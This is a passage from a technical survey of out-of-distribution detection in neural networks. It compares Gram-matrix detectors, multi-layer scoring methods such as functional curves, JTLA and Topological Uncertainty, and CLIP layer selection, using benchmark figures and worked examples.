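Two of their other results fit this explanation. Higher orders made detection worse on both networks when CIFAR-10 was familiar and CIFAR-100 unfamiliar. Leaving out the normalization raised the ResNet's AUROC on that pair from 0.79 to 0.84, perhaps because the deep layers, which have the most channels, then counted for more. This change made almost no difference for the DenseNet on that pair, and more than doubled the average FPR95 on the easier pairs.

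Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (2019), in *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, point out the same weakness. They fine-tuned the network to give uncertain predictions on a large set of extra images, then applied the Gram detector. For a network trained on house numbers, this reduced the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 14.3% to 1.7%. But the fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and they did not test the combination on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

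### Benchmarks since 2023

Later comparisons are much less favorable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same trained networks, reports these AUROCs for the Gram detector and for plain softmax confidence:

| Trained on | Gram, near-OOD | Softmax, near-OOD | Gram, far-OOD | Softmax, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.587 | 0.880 | 0.717 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.803 | 0.734 | 0.778 |
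| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.677 | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.617 | 0.760 | 0.797 | 0.852 |

The Gram detector performed worse than softmax confidence in every column. *BootOOD* (2025) reports similar figures for CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.53 for near-OOD and 0.70 for far-OOD images.

In the original tests on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the far-OOD AUROCs were all about 0.98 or higher. The later benchmarks use different networks and unfamiliar datasets, and perhaps a different implementation, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. The choice of dataset does matter. In *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the Gram detector on an ImageNet ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.96 for handwritten digits but 0.83 for photographs of surface textures. ImageNet contains many different textures, so its ranges may be too wide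 to exclude new ones.

Other detectors also fall short. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (*ICONIC-444*, 2026) photographed grains, nuts, plastics and other small objects falling through a sorting machine, and tested 22 post-hoc detectors on the images. They conclude that robust detection is still unsolved, even for objects very unlike the training data.

Gram matrices also work for transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. *Gram-MMD* multiplies these numbers in pairs and sums the products over patches instead of positions. Because the numbers can be negative, even orders don't distinguish features that rise together from features that move in opposite directions. For example, values of 1 and −2 at a single patch give an entry of −2 at order 1 but +2 at order 2.

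*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tested 40 detection methods, including the Gram detector, using three networks, one of which was a vision transformer. The images were medical and industrial, with small additions such as ink marks on photographs of skin. Most methods detected ink better when its color resembled that of the lesion, and this effect was larger for detectors based on hidden features than for those based on the network's output. The suggested reason is that color varies widely in the training features, so many detectors give little weight to changes in color. Minimum and maximum bounds could have the same problem, since a channel that varies a lot in training has a wide range.

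### A search for unknown gravitational waves

Physicists find most gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes, by comparing detector data with predicted signals. This method doesn't work for sources nobody has predicted. *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources* (Marianer, Poznanski and Prochaska, 2020) used the Gram detector to look for signals from such sources in data from the two LIGO observatories.

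They turned every two seconds of data into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is over time. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network to sort spectrograms into 20 classes, mostly known types of noise called glitches, with 97.3% accuracy. To save time, they computed only the first-order Gram matrix, in 26 of the layers. They set the threshold so that people could inspect all the flagged spectrograms by eye.

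The search covered about a million spectrograms from each observatory, or 13% of the time when both were recording during the first two observing runs. The Gram detector flagged 378:

- 176 contained known types of glitch, many of them faint, cut off or overlapping.
- 122 had no visible pattern.
- 25 contained artificial signals that the LIGO teams had added to test their equipment.
- 55 contained other patterns. Each appeared at only one observatory, whereas a gravitational wave strong enough to leave such a pattern should appear at both.

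The search therefore found no candidates. To test what it could detect, Marianer and colleagues added simulated signals to the data. The detector missed short bursts, which look much like familiar glitches. It caught more than half of the rising-frequency signals in only three of the ten settings they tried, and only when the signals were strong. It also missed most simulated supernovae, even at about 650 light-years, which is very close by astronomical standards.

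A density estimate did worse than the Gram detector, missing all 25 artificial signals and all the simulated ones with a rising frequency. However, Marianer and colleagues had compressed a layer of 100 neurons to two dimensions before estimating the density, which may have removed the relevant differences. The Gram detector also used many more layers.

### Medical classifiers

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) applied the Gram detector to three medical networks, for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's tremor. All three networks made confident but meaningless predictions on irrelevant inputs. For example, the skin network classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. The table compares the AUROC of the Gram detector with those of the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score.

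| Network | Unfamiliar data | Gram | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Faces | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Skin lesions | Another lesion collection | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Lung sounds | Sounds from YouTube | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Lung sounds | Recordings from another stethoscope | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Parkinson's disease | Everyday and sports activities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
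| Parkinson's disease | Healthy people imitating a tremor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Irrelevant inputs were again easy to detect, and new data of the same kind as the training data were harder. Failing to flag some of these new data is not always a mistake, because the skin network still classified 74% of the other lesion collection correctly. Flagging all of those images would have rejected many correct answers.

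A simpler version of the detector may be enough for skin images. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version that uses only the first-order matrix and caps large activations. On four networks and six unfamiliar collections, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, about the same as the original detector's. But the collections contained images such as everyday objects, colon tissue, healthy skin and partly covered lesions, so the test did not show whether either version would detect a new skin disease.

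Park and colleagues also studied how people respond to such a detector. They converted its output to a confidence score from 0 to 100 and showed simulated diagnoses to 192 people online, with and without the score. A high score increased people's trust in a diagnosis and made them more willing to act on it.

This is useful only if the score is low when the network is wrong. The lung network's accuracy on the recordings from another stethoscope was 2.1%, so far below chance that the two collections may also have been labelled differently. The Gram detector accepted 58% of these recordings at the usual threshold. Under Park and colleagues' conversion, each accepted recording would receive a confidence score of at least 90.

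## Correlations from one layer to the next in image classifiers

The Gram detector adds up an image's deviations across all the layers of a network. The total grows with every layer that responds unusually, but it doesn't show whether those responses normally occur together. A change in an early layer often carries through to later ones.

### What a sum of layer scores misses

Suppose two layers each give familiar images an average score of 5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the layers. One image scores 6 and 6, and another scores 7 and 5. Both pairs of scores add up to 12, but the first image is ordinary because the two scores usually rise together. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average pair of scores is about 1, while the second image's is about 21.

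A sum can also count the same evidence several times. If five neighboring layers all respond to one ink mark on a photograph, the mark counts five times toward the total, while a problem that only one layer detects counts once.

Some detectors learn a separate weight for each layer from examples of unfamiliar inputs. This doesn't solve the problem in the two-layer example. With weights of 1 and −1, a detector would flag the scores 7 and 5 but rate 5 and 7 as more familiar, even though both pairs are equally rare. The weights also depend on the unfamiliar examples used for training, so they may work poorly on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

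### Layer scores as a curve

In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) treat an image's layer scores as a curve from the first layer to the last. They compare this curve with a typical curve from the training data, using a frozen network and no unfamiliar examples.

To score layer $\ell$, they first average the training activations of each class $y$, which gives a vector $\mu_{\ell,y}$. The score of a new image with activations $z_\ell$ is

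$$d_\ell(x) = \sum_{y} p_y(x)\,\lVert z_\ell\rVert \cos\angle(z_\ell,\, \mu_{\ell,y}),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $y$. The rest of each term measures how far the activations extend in the direction of that class's average. For example, let the activations be (3, 4), with the cat average pointing along the first axis and the dog average along the second. If the network gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1. The logits count as one more layer.

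The reference curve is the average of the training curves, after dividing each layer's scores by the largest training score $m_\ell$ in that layer:

$$\bar u_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{d_\ell(x_i)}{m_\ell}, \qquad s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{d_\ell(x)}{m_\ell}\,\bar u_\ell.$$

The second formula compares a new image with the reference by multiplying their curves at each layer and adding the products. A low $s(x)$ marks the image as unfamiliar.

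Dadalto and colleagues plotted the layers' training scores and found that they were correlated from one layer to the next. In another plot, familiar and unfamiliar images had differently shaped curves, especially over the last five layers.

Their comparison uses less of this shape than the description suggests. Take a network with four layers whose rescaled training scores all lie between 0.2 and 1, and whose typical curves rise with depth:

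| Curve | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | $s(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| Falling | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| Dipping | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| Lower, same shape | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.18 |

Every value is within its training range, so a range check on each layer accepts all four curves. The falling curve has an unusual shape and gets a low score, because the later layers have the largest reference values and so count the most. But the dipping curve, which also has an unusual shape, scores the same as the reference. The last curve has the typical shape and is only slightly lower throughout, yet it gets the lowest score.

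Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that their score is equivalent to a linear model. It is a weighted sum of layer scores, with weights that come from the training data, not from unfamiliar examples. Shuffling the layers the same way in both curves doesn't change the score.

### How well the curves work

The main experiments used five networks trained on ImageNet and four unfamiliar collections: plants, two sets of scenes, and surface textures. These are the average AUROCs, with the Mahalanobis distance computed only in the last hidden layer:

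| Network | Curves | ReAct | Nearest neighbors | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.932 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.649 |
| BiT-S-101 | 0.900 | 0.707 | 0.830 | 0.799 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.878 | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.658 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.834 | 0.882 |

The curves had the best average among the 13 methods on the four convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, their FPR95 was 25.5%, compared with 32.2% for ReAct, which caps large activations. On ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, several methods did as well or better. Replacing only the layer score with the Mahalanobis distance raised the transformer's AUROC to 0.888.

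Some texture images resemble ImageNet classes. For example, the texture category "honeycombed" overlaps with the ImageNet class "honeycomb", which contains natural honeycombs. The energy score wrongly accepted 108 of the honeycombed images, and the curves accepted 20. Some of those 20 showed real honeycombs, so accepting them was arguably correct.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the curves had an average AUROC of 0.968 over seven unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.944 for ReAct. The improvement came from collections such as house numbers, where the curves reached 0.990 and nearest neighbors 0.949. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD collection, the curves scored 0.894, slightly below nearest neighbors at 0.898.

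An experiment on DenseNet-121 compared different ways of combining the same layer scores:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 0.905 |
| Comparison with the reference curve | 0.924 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.870 |
| Euclidean distance from the average curve | 0.869 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average curve | 0.801 |

A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the familiar data. Comparing whole curves improved on the last hidden layer by about 0.02, while the three general-purpose methods made detection worse. Dadalto and colleagues suggest that those methods fail because the layers depend on each other. That seems unlikely for the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account and still did worst. A more likely reason is that a distance grows with any departure from the average, including unusually high scores,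 which the curve comparison treats as a sign of familiarity. The result supports combining several layers, but it isn't evidence that the correlations between them help.

The method needs labelled training data to compute the class averages. For the reference curve, 1% of the training images (about 13,000 for ImageNet) gave very good results. Scoring added 15% to the running time of ResNet-50 but more than doubled the transformer's. The curves use only the output of each large block of layers, because including every convolutional layer made them noisy enough to need smoothing.

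### Testing layers in pairs

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, test pairs of layers directly. Their framework, JTLA, works with any layer score that grows as an input becomes more unusual, including the Gram deviation. Their own score relies on nearest neighbors:

1. In each layer, find the $k$ labelled images whose activations are closest to those of the new image, and count how many belong to each class.
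2. Compare these counts with the ones that are typical of familiar images with the same predicted label:

$$T_\ell = \sum_i k_i \log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of neighbors from class $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the typical share of that class.

3. Convert each score into a p-value, the probability that a familiar image with the same predicted label would score at least as high. Do the same for each pair of layers, using the probability that both scores would be at least as high:

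$$q_\ell = P(T_\ell \ge t_\ell), \qquad q_{\ell m} = P(T_\ell \ge t_\ell \text{ and } T_m \ge t_m).$$

4. Combine all the p-values into one number, and flag the image if that number is too low.

For instance, the ten nearest neighbors of an image labelled "cat" might typically be nine cats and one dog. An image with those neighbors scores 0. An image whose neighbors are five cats and five dogs scores $5\log(5/9) + 5\log(5/1)$, or about 5.1.

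Suppose that 100 of 1,000 familiar cat images score at least as high as the new image in layer 1, and 100 do so in layer 2, so both p-values are 0.1. If the layers were independent, about 10 images would score that high in both, and the p-value for the pair would be 0.01. If the same 100 images score that high in both layers, the p-value for the pair is 0.1, and the second high score adds no evidence.

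But the pair test can't detect a mismatch between layers. Suppose the layers normally agree, and the new image scores in the highest 10% in layer 1 but in the lowest 10% in layer 2. This combination may never occur in the familiar data. Yet every familiar image that scores high in layer 1 also exceeds the new image's low score in layer 2, so the pair p-value is 0.1, the same as for layer 1 alone.

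JTLA can combine the p-values in two ways. Fisher's method adds their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the p-values, and assumes that the tests are independent. The harmonic mean method adds their reciprocals and is less sensitive to dependence. For example, if one image has p-values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, the products are 0.001 and 0.0025, so Fisher's method ranks the first image as more unusual. The reciprocals sum to 30 and 104, so the harmonic mean method ranks the second as more unusual, because the p-value of 0.01 contributes 100 of the 104.

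Layers are clearly not independent, but assuming that they are doesn't by itself cause extra false alarms. JTLA sets its threshold from the combined scores of familiar images, so the threshold already reflects how the layers depend on each other.

A third version treats an image's scores in all layers as a single point instead of using pairs. It flags the image if this point is unusually far from the points of familiar images with the same predicted label. It can detect a mismatch, but it needs more data to estimate what is normal.

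### Do the pairs help?

Raghuram and colleagues measured the effect of the pairs on adversarial images, which are photographs that an attacker changes slightly to make the network misclassify them. They used two attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, on networks trained on house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are adversarial, averaged over different thresholds:

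| Version | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, Fisher | 0.739 | 0.963 | 0.773 | 0.967 |
| Layers and pairs, Fisher | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |
| All layers as one point | 0.716 | 0.956 | 0.744 | 0.965 |

Adding the pairs made no meaningful difference, and the version that models all the layers jointly was slightly worse. Raghuram and colleagues suspect their 500 to 5,000 images per class were too few for the joint version. Using several layers helped in most cases. Using only the logits lowered average precision on PGD images from 0.738 to 0.635 for SVHN and from 0.771 to 0.740 for CIFAR-10.

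The experiments on OOD images included distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and from new classes in CIFAR-100. JTLA beat two other detectors that learn only from familiar data, but it did not match the Mahalanobis detector. That detector had the advantage of training on unfamiliar images from half of the OOD classes, and the test used the other half. These experiments didn't compare JTLA with and without the pairs, so it is still unknown whether pairs help on ordinary unfamiliar images.

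JTLA needs labelled familiar images that the network did not train on. For CIFAR-10, each run used 8,000 of them. The only setting is the number of neighbors, which a fixed rule derives from the amount of data. To make the neighbor search manageable, Raghuram and colleagues compressed the layers, in one case from 65,536 numbers to 330. The CIFAR-10 network had eight representations, including the input and the logits, which make 28 pairs. A hundred layers would make 4,950, so JTLA treats the pairs as optional. An average run on CIFAR-10 took 2.7 minutes, compared with 15 for the Mahalanobis detector, which was faster than JTLA on SVHN.

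### Topological Uncertainty

*Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) represents the connections between neighboring layers as a graph that links every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. The strength of the link from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is $|W_{ij}\,z_i|$, where $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for a given image and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection.

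The graph between two layers of 512 neurons has 262,144 lines, so the method summarizes it using persistence, an idea from topology. The method starts with all the neurons unconnected and adds the lines one at a time, from strongest to weakest. It records the strength of each line that joins two separate groups of neurons and ignores lines between neurons already in the same group. The list of recorded strengths, called the persistence diagram, shows how strong a connection must be to hold the different parts of the graph together.

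Suppose the first layer has neurons a and b, with activations 2 and 1, and the second layer has neurons c and d. The weights are 1.5 from a to c, 0.5 from a to d, 2 from b to c and −0.4 from b to d, so the line strengths are 3, 1, 2 and 0.4. In order of decreasing strength, the line from a to c joins those two neurons at strength 3, the line from b to c adds b at strength 2, and the line from a to d adds d at strength 1. The last line connects b and d, which are already in the same group, so its strength is not recorded and the diagram is (3, 2, 1). In general, a graph with $N+1$ neurons gives $N$ recorded strengths, $w_1 \ge \dots \ge w_N$.

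To compare two diagrams, match their values in order:

$$\text{Dist}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - w'_i)^2.$$

If another input reverses the activations, so that a is 1 and b is 2, the diagram is (4, 1.5, 0.8). Its distance from the first is the square root of (1 + 0.25 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.66.

For each layer and each predicted label, Lacombe and colleagues store the average diagram of the training inputs. The Topological Uncertainty of a new input is the distance between its diagram and the stored average for its predicted label, averaged over the layers. A high value means the input activates the network's connections in an unusual way.

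Each graph spans two layers but captures little about how their activations depend on each other. A frozen network's weights are the same for every input, so only the first layer's activations can change the graph. The method then averages the distances over the layers, so it has the same weakness as any other sum of layer scores.

The diagram also omits which neurons the lines connect. If all four weights in the example were 1, activations of 2 and 1 would give the diagram (2, 2, 1), and so would activations of 1 and 2. The distance between the two inputs would be zero, even though a different neuron responds most strongly to each.

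### Results on molecules and images

The best results came from two small collections of chemical graphs, MUTAG (188 graphs) and COX2 (467 graphs). The classifiers had one hidden layer of 32 neurons and received 40 numbers describing each graph. Topological Uncertainty separated each collection from the other, and from random graphs of similar size, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. Softmax confidence did worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.01 and 0.31, because the networks assigned higher confidence to unfamiliar graphs than to familiar ones.

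Images were harder. These are the AUROCs for a network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | Topological Uncertainty | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.947 | 0.583 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.882 | 0.272 |
| Clothing | 0.864 | 0.549 |
| Uniform noise | 0.802 | 0.318 |
| House numbers | 0.658 | 0.276 |
| Surface textures | 0.573 | 0.326 |

Topological Uncertainty beat softmax confidence every time, but softmax confidence did unusually badly in this test. Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85 for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, well above what either method achieved here. Lacombe and colleagues took their network design from a software tutorial. They compared their method only with softmax confidence, so the table doesn't show how their method ranks against other detectors.

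Lacombe and colleagues also checked whether Topological Uncertainty tracks accuracy. When they inverted up to 500 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell and Topological Uncertainty rose, but confidence stayed close to 100%. Blurring the digits was an easier case, in which both confidence and Topological Uncertainty reflected the loss of accuracy. They stress that Topological Uncertainty is not guaranteed to track accuracy in general.

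In another experiment, they trained 45 networks, each to distinguish one pair of digits, and used Topological Uncertainty to decide which ones to trust on images of an unknown pair. The five networks with the lowest Topological Uncertainty were on average 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points. A perfect selection method would give a difference of about 50 points, because the best networks are almost 100% accurate and the worst only guess.

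The method groups training inputs by the network's predictions, so it does not need their true labels. But it is slow. Building the graph for one image and one layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs took up to 0.9 seconds on a laptop processor, and finding the persistence diagram took another 0.03 seconds. Different software could probably build the graph faster. For the convolutional digit network, Lacombe and colleagues used only the last two layers.

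### Topology with a distribution over weights

Topological Uncertainty measures how unusual an input is for one fixed set of weights. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend it to Bayesian neural networks, whose training produces a distribution over plausible weights. They draw several sets of weights from this distribution, compute the input's diagrams for each set, and measure how much the diagrams vary:

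$$\text{pTU}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{Var}_\theta\bigl[D_\ell(x,\theta)\bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of weights, $D_\ell$ is the diagram for layer $\ell$, and pTU stands for predictive topological uncertainty. If two sets of weights gave the diagrams (3, 2, 1) and (5, 2, 1), the average would be (4, 2, 1) and the variance 1/3.

This is closer to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, because it compares several models that all fit the data. But it measures how much the strength of connections varies between models, and two models can have very different connections yet make the same prediction. It also requires Bayesian training, so it can't be applied to an ordinary pretrained network.

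Yeh and Yang tested whole datasets instead of single inputs. They computed pTU for every image in a familiar set and a new set, using 30 draws of the weights, and measured the distance between the two distributions. They then shuffled the images between the sets many times to see how often a distance that large arises by chance. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the images were all grayscale and 28 by 28 pixels.

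| New data | Network trained on SVHN | Network trained on MNIST | Network trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.001 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The numbers are p-values, and a value below 0.05 means the test flags the new data as unfamiliar. It flagged every unfamiliar dataset, but it also came close to flagging familiar clothing images. Yeh and Yang describe CIFAR-10 as a miss for the network trained on house numbers, although they report a p-value of 0.026, which is below the threshold. They attribute the weak result to that network's accuracy of only 70%.

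The test checks for any difference between the two distributions, so it would also flag a dataset with unusually low pTU, and a low p-value doesn't show that the model is more uncertain about the new data. Brightness can also affect the result, because doubling every pixel value doubles the strength of every line in the first graph, which quadruples the variance in that layer. In another experiment, Yeh and Yang added noise to clothing images and gradually raised the noise's average value, which also brightened the images. The test flagged the images more often as this average rose, but brightness alone may explain part of the increase.

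### Predictions from intermediate layers

Another option is to read uncertainty from predictions made at intermediate layers, where feature collapse may not yet have hidden what makes an input unfamiliar. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) do this in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions* (TULIP).

An ordinary pretrained classifier makes a prediction only at its last layer, so TULIP needs extra classifiers at the intermediate layers, trained on labelled data. MOOD, an earlier detector, also relies on classifiers at several depths. Dadalto and colleagues point out that MOOD works only with a special architecture that trains those classifiers as part of the network, while their own curves need only averages of activations from a frozen network.

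## Choosing and combining layers in large pretrained vision models

TULIP and MOOD need extra classifiers to get predictions from intermediate layers, but CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, does not. Its last step projects an image's features into a space shared with text, and the same projection works on the output of earlier layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) applied the projection to intermediate layers to test whether they carry information about unfamiliar images that the last layer lacks.

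### A score from every layer

Their starting point is maximum concept matching (MCM), an existing detector that uses only CLIP's last layer. It compares the image with a short text for each familiar class, such as "a photo of a cat", and takes the highest softmax probability. For layer $\ell$, the score is

$$S_\ell(x) = \max_j \frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(I_\ell(x), T_j)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_k \exp\bigl(\cos(I_\ell(x), T_k)/\tau\bigr)},$$

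where $I_\ell(x)$ is the projected output of the layer, $T_j$ is the text vector for class $j$, and $\tau$ controls how sharp the probabilities are. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar. With $\tau = 1$, an image whose cosine similarity is 0.30 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog" scores 0.525. An airplane with similarities of 0.21 and 0.20 scores 0.502. The difference is small, but a detector only needs the airplane to rank lower.

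Meza De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with six other kinds of vision model. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder also learn from images paired with text, DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3 learn from images without labels, and the sixth kind is ordinary supervised transformers. If a model had a classification head, the researchers applied it to every layer and used the softmax confidence.

In most models, the last layer was the best single detector and early layers were poor. Any benefit from intermediate layers therefore has to come from combining them with the last one. The combined score is a plain average over a set of layers $C$:

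$$S(x; C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{\ell \in C} S_\ell(x).$$

### Choosing layers by entropy

A model with 12 layers has 562 sets of up to five layers that include the last one. To choose between them without unfamiliar images or labels, the method computes the combined scores of a collection of familiar images for each set and sorts the scores into a histogram. It then picks the set whose histogram has the lowest entropy:

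$$C^* = \arg\min_C H(C), \qquad H(C) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. Suppose one set of layers puts 90% of the familiar images in one bin and 10% in another, while a second set spreads them evenly over four bins. The entropies are 0.33 and 1.39 (in natural logarithms), so the method picks the first set. The search takes about 50 seconds.

The reasoning behind the entropy rule is that tightly grouped scores for familiar images leave more room to separate unfamiliar ones. Across many sets of CLIP layers, lower entropy went with a lower FPR95, especially when the sets were small. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since a score that is the same for every image has an entropy of zero and detects nothing. Random selection did about as well on average as the rule's closest competitors, but its results varied widely, so part of the rule's value is that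 it avoids bad sets.

### How much the extra layers help

The table shows FPR95 with ImageNet as the familiar data. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are versions of CLIP that divide an image into patches 16 or 32 pixels wide.

| Unfamiliar images | ViT-B/16, last layer | ViT-B/16, combined | ViT-B/32, last layer | ViT-B/32, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 30.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 12.0% |
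| Scenes (SUN) | 37.4% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| Scenes (Places) | 43.7% | 35.7% | 46.7% | 35.7% |
| Surface textures | 57.3% | 25.5% | 60.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 42.3% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 29.0% |

The average AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.935 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.899 to 0.934 on ViT-B/32. Textures became much easier to detect on both models, but on ViT-B/16 the extra layers made one of the two scene collections harder to detect.

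Near-OOD images also became easier to detect. AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.810 on NINCO and from 0.627 to 0.704 on SSB-hard. At the usual threshold, the detector still accepted 75% of these images on average, down from 85%.

When the familiar data came from Pascal-VOC, a collection of images of everyday objects, the average FPR95 fell from 40% to 27% on ViT-B/16 but only from 45% to 44% on ViT-B/32. On ImageNet, the FPR95 of the larger ViT-L/14 hardly changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%. The gain was also smaller for CSP, a stronger detector that adds text labels for things outside the familiar classes. Its FPR95 fell from 17.5% to 15.5%.

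### Why dissimilar layers help

Meza De la Jara and colleagues measured the similarity between layers to find out why some models benefit more than others. They used SVCCA, which finds the combinations of neurons in two layers whose activations are most strongly correlated across many images, and averages those correlations. Similarity fell sharply with distance between layers in CLIP but more slowly in supervised models, so distant layers in the supervised models still contained much of the same information.

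The effect of similarity on an average follows from a standard formula. If $n$ layer scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr).$$

Suppose that in each of two layers, familiar images score 1 higher than unfamiliar ones on average, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Either layer alone has an AUROC of 0.76. If the two scores are perfectly correlated within each group, their average is no better. If they are uncorrelated, the average keeps the gap of 1 but its standard deviation drops to 0.71, which raises the AUROC to 0.84.

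Each layer also has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images to some extent on its own. If the second layer scores both kinds alike, averaging halves the gap between their scores, and the AUROC drops to 0.69. This may be why combining three to six layers worked best and adding more often made results worse.

*Mysteries of the Deep* includes a proposition that averaging scores across layers makes the gap between the mean scores larger than in any single layer. That cannot be true, because the gap after averaging equals the average of the single-layer gaps, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The benefit of averaging has to come from how the scores vary around their means.

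Dissimilarity between layers also only partly explains when combining them helps. The smaller CLIP models often give the same most likely class at different depths, even though the activations differ. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which also learn from image-text pairs, agree less across depths and benefit less reliably from combining layers. In the supervised models, early layers give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. However, these models' classification heads were trained only on the last layer's output, so an early layer may score poorly because the head cannot use the information in it.

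### The best layers depend on the data

Meza De la Jara and colleagues also ranked the sets of layers by their actual detection performance on the unfamiliar images. Within one familiar dataset, the best sets shared many layers. But only four sets were among both the 50 best for ImageNet and the 50 best for Pascal-VOC. No set was best for both datasets, but those four did nearly as well as the sets the entropy rule chose separately for each dataset, with an average FPR95 of 30.0% compared with 28.8%.

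The best depth also changes with the type of image. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) extends the entropy rule to medical images by computing entropy at several histogram resolutions. Early layers gave the best detection on microscope images of tissue. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues offer a possible reason in *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026). They trained simple classifiers on the layers of pretrained vision transformers and found that deeper layers became less useful mainly when the new images differed from the pretraining data. Their experiments measured classification accuracy, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

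If the best layers vary between datasets, they may also vary between images. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) trained a small network to choose a set of CLIP layers for each image, leaving CLIP frozen. The average FPR95 on ImageNet was 18.9%, compared with 30.7% for the fixed set from *Mysteries of the Deep*. Training required a few labelled familiar images and web images of other things. When crops of the familiar images replaced the web images, the FPR95 rose to 26.7%, so much of the improvement depended on having real examples of unfamiliar things. The method also used a stronger base score that takes individual image patches into account, which makes the comparison with the fixed set less direct.

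### One distance across several layers

Averaging layer scores can miss a mismatch between layers, such as the active ear neuron and inactive fur channel that the line drawing of a cat produces. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, look for such mismatches by joining the features of several layers into one list and computing a single Mahalanobis distance. The method works on a frozen network, but it needs labelled training images:

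1. Divide each layer's features by their length, so that layers with large activations don't dominate.
2. For each layer, subtract the average of each image's class and compute the covariance matrix of what remains. Its eigenvalues are the variances along the layer's main directions of variation.
3. Rescale the eigenvalues to sum to one, giving $\bar\lambda_i$, and compute their entropy $H_\ell$. Divide it by the number of features $D_\ell$, and find how much the result drops from the layer before:

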